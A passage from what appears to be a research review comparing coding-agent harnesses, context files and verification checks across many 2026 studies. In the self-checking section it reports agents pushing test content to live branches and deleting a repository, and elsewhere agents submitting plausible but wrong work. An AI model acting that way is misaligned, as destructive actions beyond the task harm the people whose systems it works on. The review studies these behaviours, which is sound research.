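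Changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. The harnesses also showed no reliable advantage on particular tasks. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which exactly one harness in a pair solved the task in each of the two runs, and it was the same harness both times in only five of them.

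A single run can easily give a misleading comparison of harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the large set, all three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

In one exception, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the large set. This was probably because the set-up limited the length of each model response, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not ask the model to continue when a response was cut off. This ended 34 trials, of which 33 failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which suggests that the limit contributed, but the increase was not statistically significant.

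With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a gap of 14 percentage points (90% interval 7 to 23). On the large set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model. Results from one model, or even from one set of tasks, are therefore weak evidence about another.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found a similar pattern on 80 private tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 did 1.25 points worse in Anthropic's own harness than in a neutral one, and GPT-5.5 did 1.25 points better in OpenAI's. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. But in Anthropic's harness, Opus did 9 points worse on repository tasks and 23.7 points better on programming-contest problems. This split needs to be replicated, because Arjmandi chose it after seeing the data and there were only 19 contest problems.

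The study by Liu and Han could still have missed effects that matter. With 45 tasks, it had at most a 62% chance of detecting any difference, however large, and only about a 50% chance of detecting a 13-point difference. With 445 scored tasks, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. It can't rule out a 3-point advantage on one model, or a slow decline in harness effects across model generations.

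The same caution applies to the narrowing that Hu and colleagues found. The lead fell from 6 points to 2.67, or from 18 tasks to 8 out of 300. If two runs disagree on 13% of tasks there too, the standard error of that change is about 2.9 points, so a fall of 3.3 points could easily be chance.

The choice of harness matters much more for small models. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three small models in six harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the gap between the best and worst harness was 28 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers switched off parts of two harnesses, which may exaggerate the spread, but the gaps among the other four were still 41, 9 and 32 points for the three models. The best harness also depended on the model. SWE-agent solved 51 tasks when running GLM-4.7-Flash, which tied it for first place, but only 22 when running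 Qwen3-Coder-Next, with which OpenHands solved 63.

### What a harness does to cost

Liu and Han found clearer differences in cost, although these also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard set, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per trial than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 trials with GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenCode solved 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. However, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

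A harness sends its instructions and tool descriptions to the model at every step. These come to 16,600 tokens (the word fragments by which companies charge) in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three, and took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, which Liu and Han cite, reports that 35 successive releases of one harness nearly doubled its token use with no significant gain on a fixed model.

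In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran 300 trials, testing two models with three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

That ratio is hard to believe because, with Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's figures come to roughly 750 tokens per turn, too few for a harness that sends the growing conversation back to the model each time. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible contributor. Arjmandi ran into the same problem. Some software counts reused input in its total and some doesn't, and the first version of Arjmandi's cost analysis overstated the neutral harness's spending by roughly five to eight times.

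### Which parts help which models

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) offers a compromise between the two views. Parts of a harness that compensate for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary as models improve, while parts that organise the work or manage a limited context may still be needed.

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simple harness and switched off individual parts to test their effects. The planning part keeps a written task list in the model's context. The tools part provides ready-made operations for reading, searching and editing files. Without it, the model has to do everything through shell commands. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, all with a 128,000-token context window.

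| Model | Full harness | Without planning | Shell only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

Results within the Nemotron family fit the first view well. The smallest model ended 69% of its runs before editing any file when it worked without planning, and 28% when it planned. For the largest model, planning barely changed the pass rate but cut costs by about 30%, mostly because the agent did less checking after its edits.

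The ready-made tools raised the smallest Nemotron model's score by 15 points and lowered the largest's by 3.6, and both differences are statistically significant. Neither the plain additive model nor the plain product model can describe this crossover interaction.

Mistral-Medium-3.5 is an exception to this pattern. It had the highest pass rate of the four with the full harness, but its pass rate fell 23.2 points when it had only the shell, and a third of those runs ended without an edit. On a second benchmark of command-line tasks, it did 6.7 points better with the shell alone. Its overall capability doesn't predict either result. The harness's effect seems to depend on whether it offers the kind of actions the model is used to taking on that kind of task.

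Context management can still matter as models improve, because even capable models can run out of context. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), with a context window of about 20,000 tokens, shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

The gains from separate parts of a harness can't be added together to get the total gain. On ProgramBench with Qwen3.7-Max, Hu and colleagues gained 4.57 points from better tools and 5.91 from specialised helper agents, but 7.37 with every part switched on. Some of the other parts lowered the score when tested alone, which may account for the shortfall.

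A harness also affects how an agent fails. Vats and Golev classified 14 in 100 OpenHands trials as submitting plausible but wrong solutions, and no Goose or OpenCode trials. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These patterns appeared with both models, though the different limits on each harness partly explain them. A benchmark counts all of these as failures, but a team's checks only have to catch the wrong solutions that an agent submits. Two harnesses with the same pass rate could therefore produce different numbers of escaped errors.

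### Why gains shrink near a 95% pass rate

A harness that always removes 30% of failures raises the pass rate by 18 percentage points for a model that fails 60% of tasks, but by only 1.5 points for one that fails 5%. Even a perfect harness could add only 5 points for the second model.

The table below shows failure rates calculated from the pass rates in Mehtiyev and Assunção, Hu and colleagues, and Liu and Han. "Tools" is a harness in the leaderboard data that Hu and colleagues use.

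| Model | Harnesses compared | Failure rates | Points saved | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent, OpenHands | 66.4%, 47.0% | 19.4 | 0.71 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent, OpenHands | 33.4%, 29.6% | 3.8 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent, Tools | 47.2%, 36.8% | 10.4 | 0.78 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent, Tools | 35.1%, 27.6% | 7.5 | 0.79 |
| Claude 4 Opus | mini-SWE-agent, Tools | 32.4%, 26.8% | 5.6 | 0.83 |
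| Claude Opus 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code | 6.9%, 4.9% | 2.0 | 0.71 |

The better harness had 29% fewer failures both with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the gap was 19.4 points, and with Claude Opus 5.5, where it was 2 points. Across three models, the Tools harness lost nearly half its advantage in points, but the share of failures it removed fell only from 22% to 17%. The exception is OpenHands, whose advantage over SWE-agent shrank on both measures, so having fewer failures left to remove can't fully explain the smaller gaps.

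The Claude Opus 5.5 result is uncertain. Of the 391 tasks, about 27 failed in mini-SWE-agent and 19 in Claude Code, and the difference isn't significant after Liu and Han correct for multiple comparisons. Their 90% interval for the difference, 0.4 to 3.9 percentage points, is compatible with Claude Code removing about 6% to 57% of the failures. Faulty tests could also hide part of the effect. If the tests wrongly reject 2% of correct solutions and never accept a faulty one, the true ratio of failures in Claude Code to failures in mini-SWE-agent is about 0.59.

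Such effects are hard to measure on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 implies that two runs give different results on about 4.5% of tasks. At that rate, a benchmark would need roughly 1,600 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 5% to 3.5%. That is more than three times as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified contains.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, conclude that their data can't settle whether a harness matters more or less as models grow. They ran five harnesses, including one of their own, on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. One harness scored almost nothing with the smallest models, which made the gap between the best and worst harnesses seem to grow with model size. Two others both earned full marks on eight of the 18 tasks with the largest model, which made the gap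 between those two seem to shrink.

### Strong models on tasks they often fail

A better test would give the strongest models tasks that they still often fail. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) did this, though with 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, rather than coding. It tested 12 recent models in up to five harnesses, with 900 attempts per pairing of model and harness. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts on average.

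The harness did not appear to matter less for better models. Across the five strongest models, the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 9.9 points, compared with 6.2 across all 11 models that ran in every harness. The five harnesses' averages were still within 2.4 points of each other, because a harness that worked poorly with one model often worked well with another.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, suggests by contrast that the harness matters less for stronger models. Scores for seven of its nine models varied by at most 2.3 points across harnesses. The other two, which varied by 3.4 and 5.3 points, were the weakest models on one of the benchmark's three families of tasks.

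The larger gaps among strong models in ShellBench may be partly due to measuring them in percentage points. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, passed 21.3% of attempts in its best harness and 15.1% in its worst, a gap of 6.2 points. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% and 55.4%, a gap of 9.9 points. For both models, the odds of passing were 1.5 times as high in the best harness as in the worst.

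## Does better context reduce errors, and for which models?

Some experiments vary little except what the model reads, so they give better evidence about context than comparisons of whole harnesses, which can't isolate its effect. In these experiments, general context files had no clear effect on how often agents succeeded, some short, well-chosen notes helped a lot, and outdated instructions led an agent to break working code.

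### Four ways for context to fail

Some of the disagreement comes from treating context only as a matter of quantity. In the refund example, the agent needed to know that the payment module expects dollars. If nothing it reads contains that fact, the context is incomplete and the model has to guess. If a line in AGENTS.md describes an older version of the module, which took cents, the context is incorrect, and an agent that follows the line will write the faulty code.

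Context can also be correct for one project but irrelevant to another. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a rule to always use conda, a tool that installs software packages. The rule suits some projects but breaks one that manages its packages with uv instead.

Even correct and relevant context can be too long to use. The model may fail to apply the line about dollars because it is one of hundreds, or long test logs may fill the context window before the agent has finished. Filling gaps is therefore risky, because every line a team adds makes the file longer and may itself be wrong or irrelevant.

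### What general context files do

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had no context files, and on 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file and once with one that its own model had generated. It also attempted each new task once with the developers' file.

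The generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be due to chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Running the agents cost 20% more on SWE-bench Lite and 23% more on the new tasks with the generated files, and up to 19% more with the developers' files.

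These results don't rule out a useful effect. For the developers' files, the p-value of 0.21 implies a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +6 points. A file that prevented 6 failures in every 100 tasks could well justify running costs that are a fifth higher.

The agents followed the context files. They used uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, and they ran more tests and read more of the code. But descriptions of how a project is organised did not help them reach the right files sooner, probably because the same information was available elsewhere in the repository. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation and reran three of the agents, the generated context files raised success by 2.7 points on average.

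*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three conditions: no context file, the full file in the prompt, and a set of topic pages the agent could open when it needed them. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, three times per condition. Claude Code passed 53.3% of attempts with no context and 55.6% in each of the other conditions. Codex passed 58.8% with no context, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the topic pages.

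Khatri could rule out only differences larger than 10 points for Claude Code and 15 points for Codex. Those bounds may be optimistic, because in Khatri's simulations the experiment detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

The failures that came closest to passing are more informative. In one, the code had to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent's code refreshed it only after a request had failed. Khatri attributes these near misses to a lack of programming skill rather than missing knowledge about the project. A line of context written for that task might still have prevented the mistake, and Khatri leaves open whether such context would help.

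Context files may also save time. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex redo 124 small pull requests from 10 projects. When Codex had the project's AGENTS.md file, its median running time fell by 28.6% and its median output tokens by 16.6%. They did not measure whether the code was correct, so Codex may have been faster partly because it did less.

This seems to conflict with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found. But agents read far more text than they write, and the median total token count rose by 1.3% in the study by Lulla and colleagues. Its pull requests were also small, with at most 100 changed lines. Khatri saw one way a file can save time. One project's file had a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and with that warning in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead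 of 3.7.

### Outdated and misleading context

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the context file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages even though every module used logging. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project, twice. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

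Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also converted the older code to the file's convention, and 17 of those runs then failed the project's tests. Xu and Wu attribute this behaviour to the way the harness presents the two sources, with the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text planted in a web page can't redirect them.

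A one-sentence fix supports this explanation. When the user's instructions gave existing code precedence over documentation, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, up from 4.2%. The share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%, with all of the gain coming from Codex because every Claude Code run had already passed. But the sentence helps only if the code is more up to date than the documentation. If a team has just adopted a new convention and not yet converted its old code, the sentence would lead agents to copy the old convention.

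Even an up-to-date rule can cause errors. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents the same rules file. Three agents' scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points, but Codex followed a rule that conflicted with the tasks, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

Models can also pick up errors from text that isn't an instruction. Programmers often disable old code by turning it into a comment. In *Comment Traps* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues took 1,000 Python files with a known defect, removed the defective passage, and asked GitHub Copilot and Cursor to fill the gap. Both tools used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now old models. The original defect reappeared in 39% to 59% of completions, depending on the tool and model.

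Putting the defective code in a nearby comment increased defects by 21% to 25% on average, and by 58% in the worst case. Telling the tools to ignore the comment removed at most 22% of the defects. The average increase ranged from 8.6 to 12.8 percentage points and was largest for the combination that already made the most errors. The product model therefore fits these averages better than the additive model.

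That fit may be partly luck, though, because the position of the comment mattered much more in Copilot than in Cursor. A comment just after the gap raised Copilot's defects by more than 43%, while a comment before the gap typically raised them by about 10%. The tools also completed only a single passage, whereas a current agent could run tests and find some of these defects.

### Short notes and long histories

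Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Context Bench*, varied relevance and length separately. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 99 bug-fixing tasks, each related to a task it had attempted earlier. The agent could use either full records of its earlier work, averaging about 25,600 tokens, or summaries of about 217 tokens. In some runs it chose what to read, and in others the researchers supplied the record or summary of the related task. Without any records or summaries, it solved 26.3% of the tasks.

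| | Agent chooses | Researchers supply the related task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full records | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| Short summaries | 22.2% | 34.3% |

Supplying the related task added 12 points with summaries but only 1 point with full records, so relevance seems to help more when the context is brief. The evidence is only suggestive because each condition had one run. If two runs typically disagree on 15% of tasks, the standard error of the 11-point difference is about 5.5 points.

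The wrong summary may be worse than none. When the agent chose which summary to use, it found the right one for only 36% of tasks, and it solved 4 percentage points fewer tasks than with no summaries. Zhu and colleagues also tested memory tools, which search earlier work automatically. Mem0 found the right earlier task 39% of the time, and the agent's success rate with it was 24.2%. The corresponding figures were 52% and 29.2% for OpenViking, and 60% and 30.3% for Supermemory. In these tests, retrieval seems to start helping when it finds the right task about half the time, although the tools also differed in how much text they returned.

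Selection is also a problem for "skills", which are packages of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. *SkillSeek* (2026) cites a test in which 39 of 49 public software-engineering skills made no difference to the pass rate. In another test it cites, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.2% of tasks with curated skills but only 40.1% when it had to search a collection of about 34,000.

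In *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol explored a set of databases and 12 sample questions, then wrote notes to use on other data-analysis tasks. With 2.5 kilobytes of notes aimed at accuracy, its success rate on those tasks rose by 19 points. With 162 kilobytes of notes on how the databases were organised, it took fewer steps to explore them but did modestly worse than with no notes. Patel and colleagues suspect that the model relied too heavily on notes fitted to a small sample. The two sets of notes differed in content as well as length, so length may not explain the difference in results.

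Liu and colleagues tested length more directly, but on writing tasks rather than code. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 instruction files with up to 3,200 items, most of them irrelevant to any one task. Expanding the file from 200 items to 3,200 reduced the average number of relevant instructions followed from 5.0 to 0.6 for Haiku and from 23.8 to 4.0 for Sonnet. Few context files are close to that long. The developers' files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested averaged 641 words, and their length had no clear relationship with success.

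In coding work, tool results often take up more space than instructions. The 29-task gain that Lewis reported from shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work came in a small window of 20,480 tokens. Under the old settings, a run ended as soon as the conversation filled the window, even if the code was unfinished. The gain was smaller in a window of 43,008 tokens, from 76 to 87 tasks. It vanished in a window of 262,144 tokens, where the agent solved 102 tasks under the old settings and 101 under the new.

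The new settings also prevented some predictable problems with commands. But help with stalls and commands should have been useful in the largest window too, so most of the gain probably came from freeing space in the context window. A team whose model has a large window should not expect the same benefit.

### Does context make up for a weaker model?

Context should help weak models more if it substitutes for capability, but strong models more if a model needs to be capable to use it well. The table compares the gains from the developers' files in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, the right summaries in a larger test by Zhu and colleagues, and Lewis's new settings in the smallest window. Each group lists its models from the highest initial success rate to the lowest.

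| Change in context | Model | Success before and after | Points gained | Ratio of successes | Ratio of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' context file | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, 70.3% | −2.9 | 0.96 | 1.11 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, 68.1% | 2.9 | 1.04 | 0.92 |
| | GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3%, 55.8% | 1.5 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| | Qwen3-30B | 45.7%, 53.6% | 7.9 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| Summary of the related task | GPT-5.3 Codex | 22.60%, 23.94% | 1.3 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
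| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.68%, 23.40% | 3.7 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| | MiniMax 2.7 | 19.68%, 22.07% | 2.4 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| | GLM-5 | 18.35%, 19.41% | 1.1 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| | Qwen3.5-plus | 16.22%, 21.54% | 5.3 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| Lewis's settings, small window | Qwen3.6 | 43, 72 of 169 | 17.2 | 1.67 | 0.77 |
| | Qwen3.8 | 32, 54 of 169 | 13.0 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| | Devstral | 22, 53 of 169 | 18.3 | 2.41 | 0.79 |
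| | Nemotron | 16, 25 of 169 | 5.3 | 1.56 | 0.94 |

The weakest model gained most on every measure from context files and summaries, which supports the idea that better context can substitute for model capability. Context files written by developers narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 27.5 points to 16.7, and summaries narrowed it from 6.4 to 4.5. But GLM-5 gained least in its group despite being the second-weakest model, and Nemotron gained least in Lewis's experiment despite being the weakest.

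Chance could explain much of this. A model that has an unlucky first run looks weak, then seems to improve when its next run is more typical. Of the six possible pairs of models, Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ most in their gains from the context files, by 10.8 points. If repeated runs disagree on 20% of tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 5.4 points, and choosing the largest of six differences makes a gap of this size more likely to arise by chance. GPT-5.3 Codex's gain from summaries is only 5 tasks out of 376.

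Even with the summaries, the agents failed 76% to 81% of the 376 tasks. They did so even though a single pull request had fixed both the earlier issue and the new one in 113 tasks, so a good summary could come close to describing the answer. One reason may be that Zhu and colleagues summarised past attempts without filtering out the poor ones, so some of the advice was probably wrong.

The choice of tasks can also determine which model appears to benefit from better context. On six of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, one agent passed only some of the time while the other always passed or always failed. A set of tasks that one model passes only some of the time will therefore tend to understate the effect of context on another.

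Skills give clearer evidence that context can help models of many kinds. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, and curated skills improved every combination's score, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. *SoK* (2026) reports that, on an earlier version of the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 with skills passed 27.7% of tasks, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 without them passed 22.0%. A team could save money by giving a smaller model good instructions. This comparison doesn't show that skills help Haiku more than Opus, because Haiku with skills could still beat Opus without them if skills added the same number of points to both.

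There is better evidence that a model must be capable to use long context well. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Sonnet followed 91% of the relevant instructions in a moderately long file of 40 items, while Haiku followed only 27%. With all 3,200 items loaded, both models followed 5%, so Sonnet's advantage disappeared.

Patel and colleagues found that strong models still lack information. They tested models from o3, released in early 2025, to GPT-5.6 Sol, released in mid-2026, and errors in running commands became rarer over that period. More than 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining failures came from misunderstanding the question or the data, for instance by using the wrong table. Total failures fell, so this share doesn't mean that such misunderstandings became more common. Patel and colleagues didn't give the notes to the weaker models, so the 19-point gain can't show whether stronger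 models benefit more.

These results would be consistent if the effect of context depends on whether the model could have found the information itself. In the refund example, a strong model might notice a variable called `amount_usd` and not need the context file, while a weak one might miss it, so context would substitute for capability. If the variable were called `amount`, and nothing else in the code revealed the unit, both models would need the file's line about dollars, and the stronger one would probably apply it more reliably.

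## How much do tests and review help, and does it depend on the model?

Good context can prevent an error, while checks such as tests and review act on work the agent has already done. Some checks block faulty work, as when a failed test stops a merge. Others return information, such as an error message or a reviewer's comment, that the agent can use to repair its work. Most experiments on single tasks measure repair, so their results are error rates after repair, not the rates at which errors get past checks.

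### How a check can add errors

Besides its miss rate, *m*, every check has a false-alarm rate, *f*, the share of sound changes it flags. Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of faulty changes and flags 20% of sound ones. The agent then revises every flagged change, which repairs half of the flagged faulty changes and breaks a quarter of the flagged sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 changes from a weak model and 1,000 from a strong one.

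| | Weak model | Strong model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty changes at first | 400 | 100 |
| Faulty changes flagged | 240 | 60 |
| Faulty changes repaired | 120 | 30 |
| Sound changes flagged | 120 | 180 |
| Sound changes broken | 30 | 45 |
| Faulty changes afterwards | 310 | 115 |

The same reviewer removes 90 errors from the weak model's work and adds 15 to the strong model's. Let *e* be the original error rate, *r* the share of flagged faulty changes that the agent repairs, and *d* the share of flagged sound changes that it damages. Then

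error rate afterwards = *e* − *e*(1 − *m*)*r* + (1 − *e*)*fd*

The check helps only if the odds of an error, *e* / (1 − *e*), exceed *fd* / ((1 − *m*)*r*). Here that threshold is 1/6, or an error rate of about 14%. A stronger model would probably repair more and damage less, which would lower the threshold.

A check that can only block changes doesn't create errors, but it can waste good work. If this reviewer could block the strong model's changes, it would stop 60 faulty ones and 180 sound ones. A check that rejects a larger share of sound changes than of faulty ones raises the faulty share of what the team merges. Some model reviewers come close to doing this. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of wrong code, and strict ones rejected 41–58% of correct code.

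### Seventeen ways to check an agent's work

An agent's decision to submit is poor evidence that its work is right. Jarmak reports that one model submitted work in every trial, but only 44% of those trials passed an outside test. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested 17 ways of adding checks. They ran seven coding models on about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and about 30 from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, with three attempts per task. On Terminal-Bench, unprompted agents ran a recognisable check after only 6–14% of the turns in which they edited files.

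The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over the seven models. With no added check, the average success rates were 55.1% on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

| Kind of check | Designs | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
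| Gates when the agent tries to finish | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Independent review | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

In the first three kinds, the agent checks its own work. The instructions and reminders tell it to run what it has built and fix any defects. When the agent tries to finish, a gate reopens the task with either a request for another check or a statement that the work is not done.

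Independent review uses a second model, the critic, which starts without the agent's conversation. It receives the task, the agent's changes and, in two of the four designs, a record of everything the agent did. It can run its own checks in the same workspace but isn't allowed to edit the result, so it reports its findings and the agent fixes the problems.

One Terminal-Bench task asked for a search pattern that finds dates on lines containing an internet address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that worked only when the date came after the address, and its tests covered only that order. The critic tried a line with the date first, the pattern failed, and the agent fixed it.

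Self-checking sometimes broke work that had been sound. When Kimi-K2.7-Code was asked to recheck a deployment task, it pushed test content to the live branches and left it there, and the run failed. The model passed the same task when it wasn't asked to recheck. Qwen3.7-Max, on that task, deleted a repository to prepare for another test and lost the script that made the deployment work.

Review was also cheaper than the strongest self-checks. Gates that rejected the agent's work raised costs by 48–76%, because the main model had to keep working. Independent review raised costs by 13–25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the critic model, Qwen3.7-Plus, is cheap.

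Further reviews added much less than the first. The success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 56.8% without review to 62.7% after one round, 65.6% after two and 66.1% after four. This design had a slightly higher baseline than the others. The first review removed about 14% of the failures, and if each later round had removed 14% of the remaining failures, the success rate would have reached 76% after four rounds. The critic may have kept missing the same faults, or the agent may have been unable to fix them in the time it had. The second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's success rate from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

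Zhang and colleagues also set 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, and had people compare the results without knowing which had been checked. On average across seven models, raters preferred independently reviewed work to the baseline by a net 13 to 24 percentage points. But Qwen3.8-Max gained 71 to 92 points, while the other six models averaged only about 4 to 13, so the overall averages are a poor guide to the gain for a typical model.

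### Do the gains follow the model's accuracy?

The effect of independent review fits the product model well across the two benchmarks. Review raised scores by fewer points on SWE-bench Verified, where the models failed less often, but the four designs removed a similar share of failures on both benchmarks (14–21% on Terminal-Bench and 13–23% on SWE-bench Verified).

The pattern does not hold across models. The table shows the average for the 13 self-checking designs and the average for the four review designs, in percentage points, from Zhang and colleagues' per-model results.

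| Model | Terminal-Bench, self-checks | Terminal-Bench, review | SWE-bench Verified, self-checks | SWE-bench Verified, review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.7-Max | +8.9 | +14.9 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +9.8 | +10.4 | −0.2 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | +1.6 | +4.5 | +3.7 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +6.1 | +9.2 | +0.1 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +0.5 | +3.0 | +3.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −3.0 | +4.2 | −0.5 | +17.0 |
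| MiniMax-M2.5 | +1.7 | +7.9 | +9.6 | +9.2 |

Qwen3.7-Max gained most from review on Terminal-Bench and almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified, while Kimi-K2.7-Code showed nearly the reverse pattern. No single measure of capability can explain both results. Baseline accuracy on a benchmark doesn't predict the gain there either. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.7-Max started at roughly 49% and Kimi-K2.7-Code at roughly 52%, yet review helped Qwen3.7-Max more than three times as much.

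The same design can help one model and hurt another. On Terminal-Bench, a gate that told the agent to run and check its work raised Qwen3.8-Max's score by 12.0 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. Single results like these are unreliable because each is based on only about 84 attempts. If two runs disagree on 20% of tasks, the standard error is about 5 points.

The averages across designs are somewhat more reliable. Qwen3.8-Max improved with all 13 self-checking designs on Terminal-Bench, while Kimi-K2.7-Code got worse with ten of them. However, each model's designs share one baseline, so if Kimi's baseline score was high by chance, every design would look harmful. The 13-point gap between the two models' averages has a standard error of about 5 points and is the largest of 21 possible gaps. It suggests, but doesn't prove, that self-checking helps Qwen and hurts Kimi.

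On SWE-bench Verified, review added 17.0 points for Kimi while self-checks added nothing. Both were compared with the same baseline, so a lucky or unlucky baseline can't explain the difference. For MiniMax-M2.5, all 17 designs helped, and review did no better than self-checking. Either that model just needs prompting to check its work, or its baseline scored low by chance. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted which SWE-bench tasks they used after seeing baseline results, which can favour tasks that failed by chance and so inflate every design's gain.

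Within the DeepSeek family, the stronger V4-Pro gained more from review than V4-Flash on both benchmarks. That would fit the idea that stronger models make better use of a reviewer's report, but gaps of 5 or 6 points between two models could easily be chance.

### Tests the agent can run, and when to check

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps an agent to have tests it can run itself. Its agents build a whole program from a vague request and can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. In one experiment, GLM-5.1 built 50 smaller programs under two conditions. In both, it could get example inputs and expected outputs by asking the user, but in one, the same examples were also in its workspace as runnable files.

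The files raised the share of test cases passed from 37.4% to 61.8%, so failures fell by 39%. The agent recovered slightly fewer of the hidden requirements with the files (61.2% against 63.8%), so extra knowledge of the requirements is unlikely to explain the improvement. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the agent being able to run the examples and debug immediately.

The gain should be discounted somewhat because the example cases count towards the final score, though Peng and colleagues report that the improvement extended beyond them. An agent that had to ask for the examples may also have obtained only some of them, in which case part of the gain would be due to context. The experiment tested only one model, so it can't show whether a stronger one would gain more or less.

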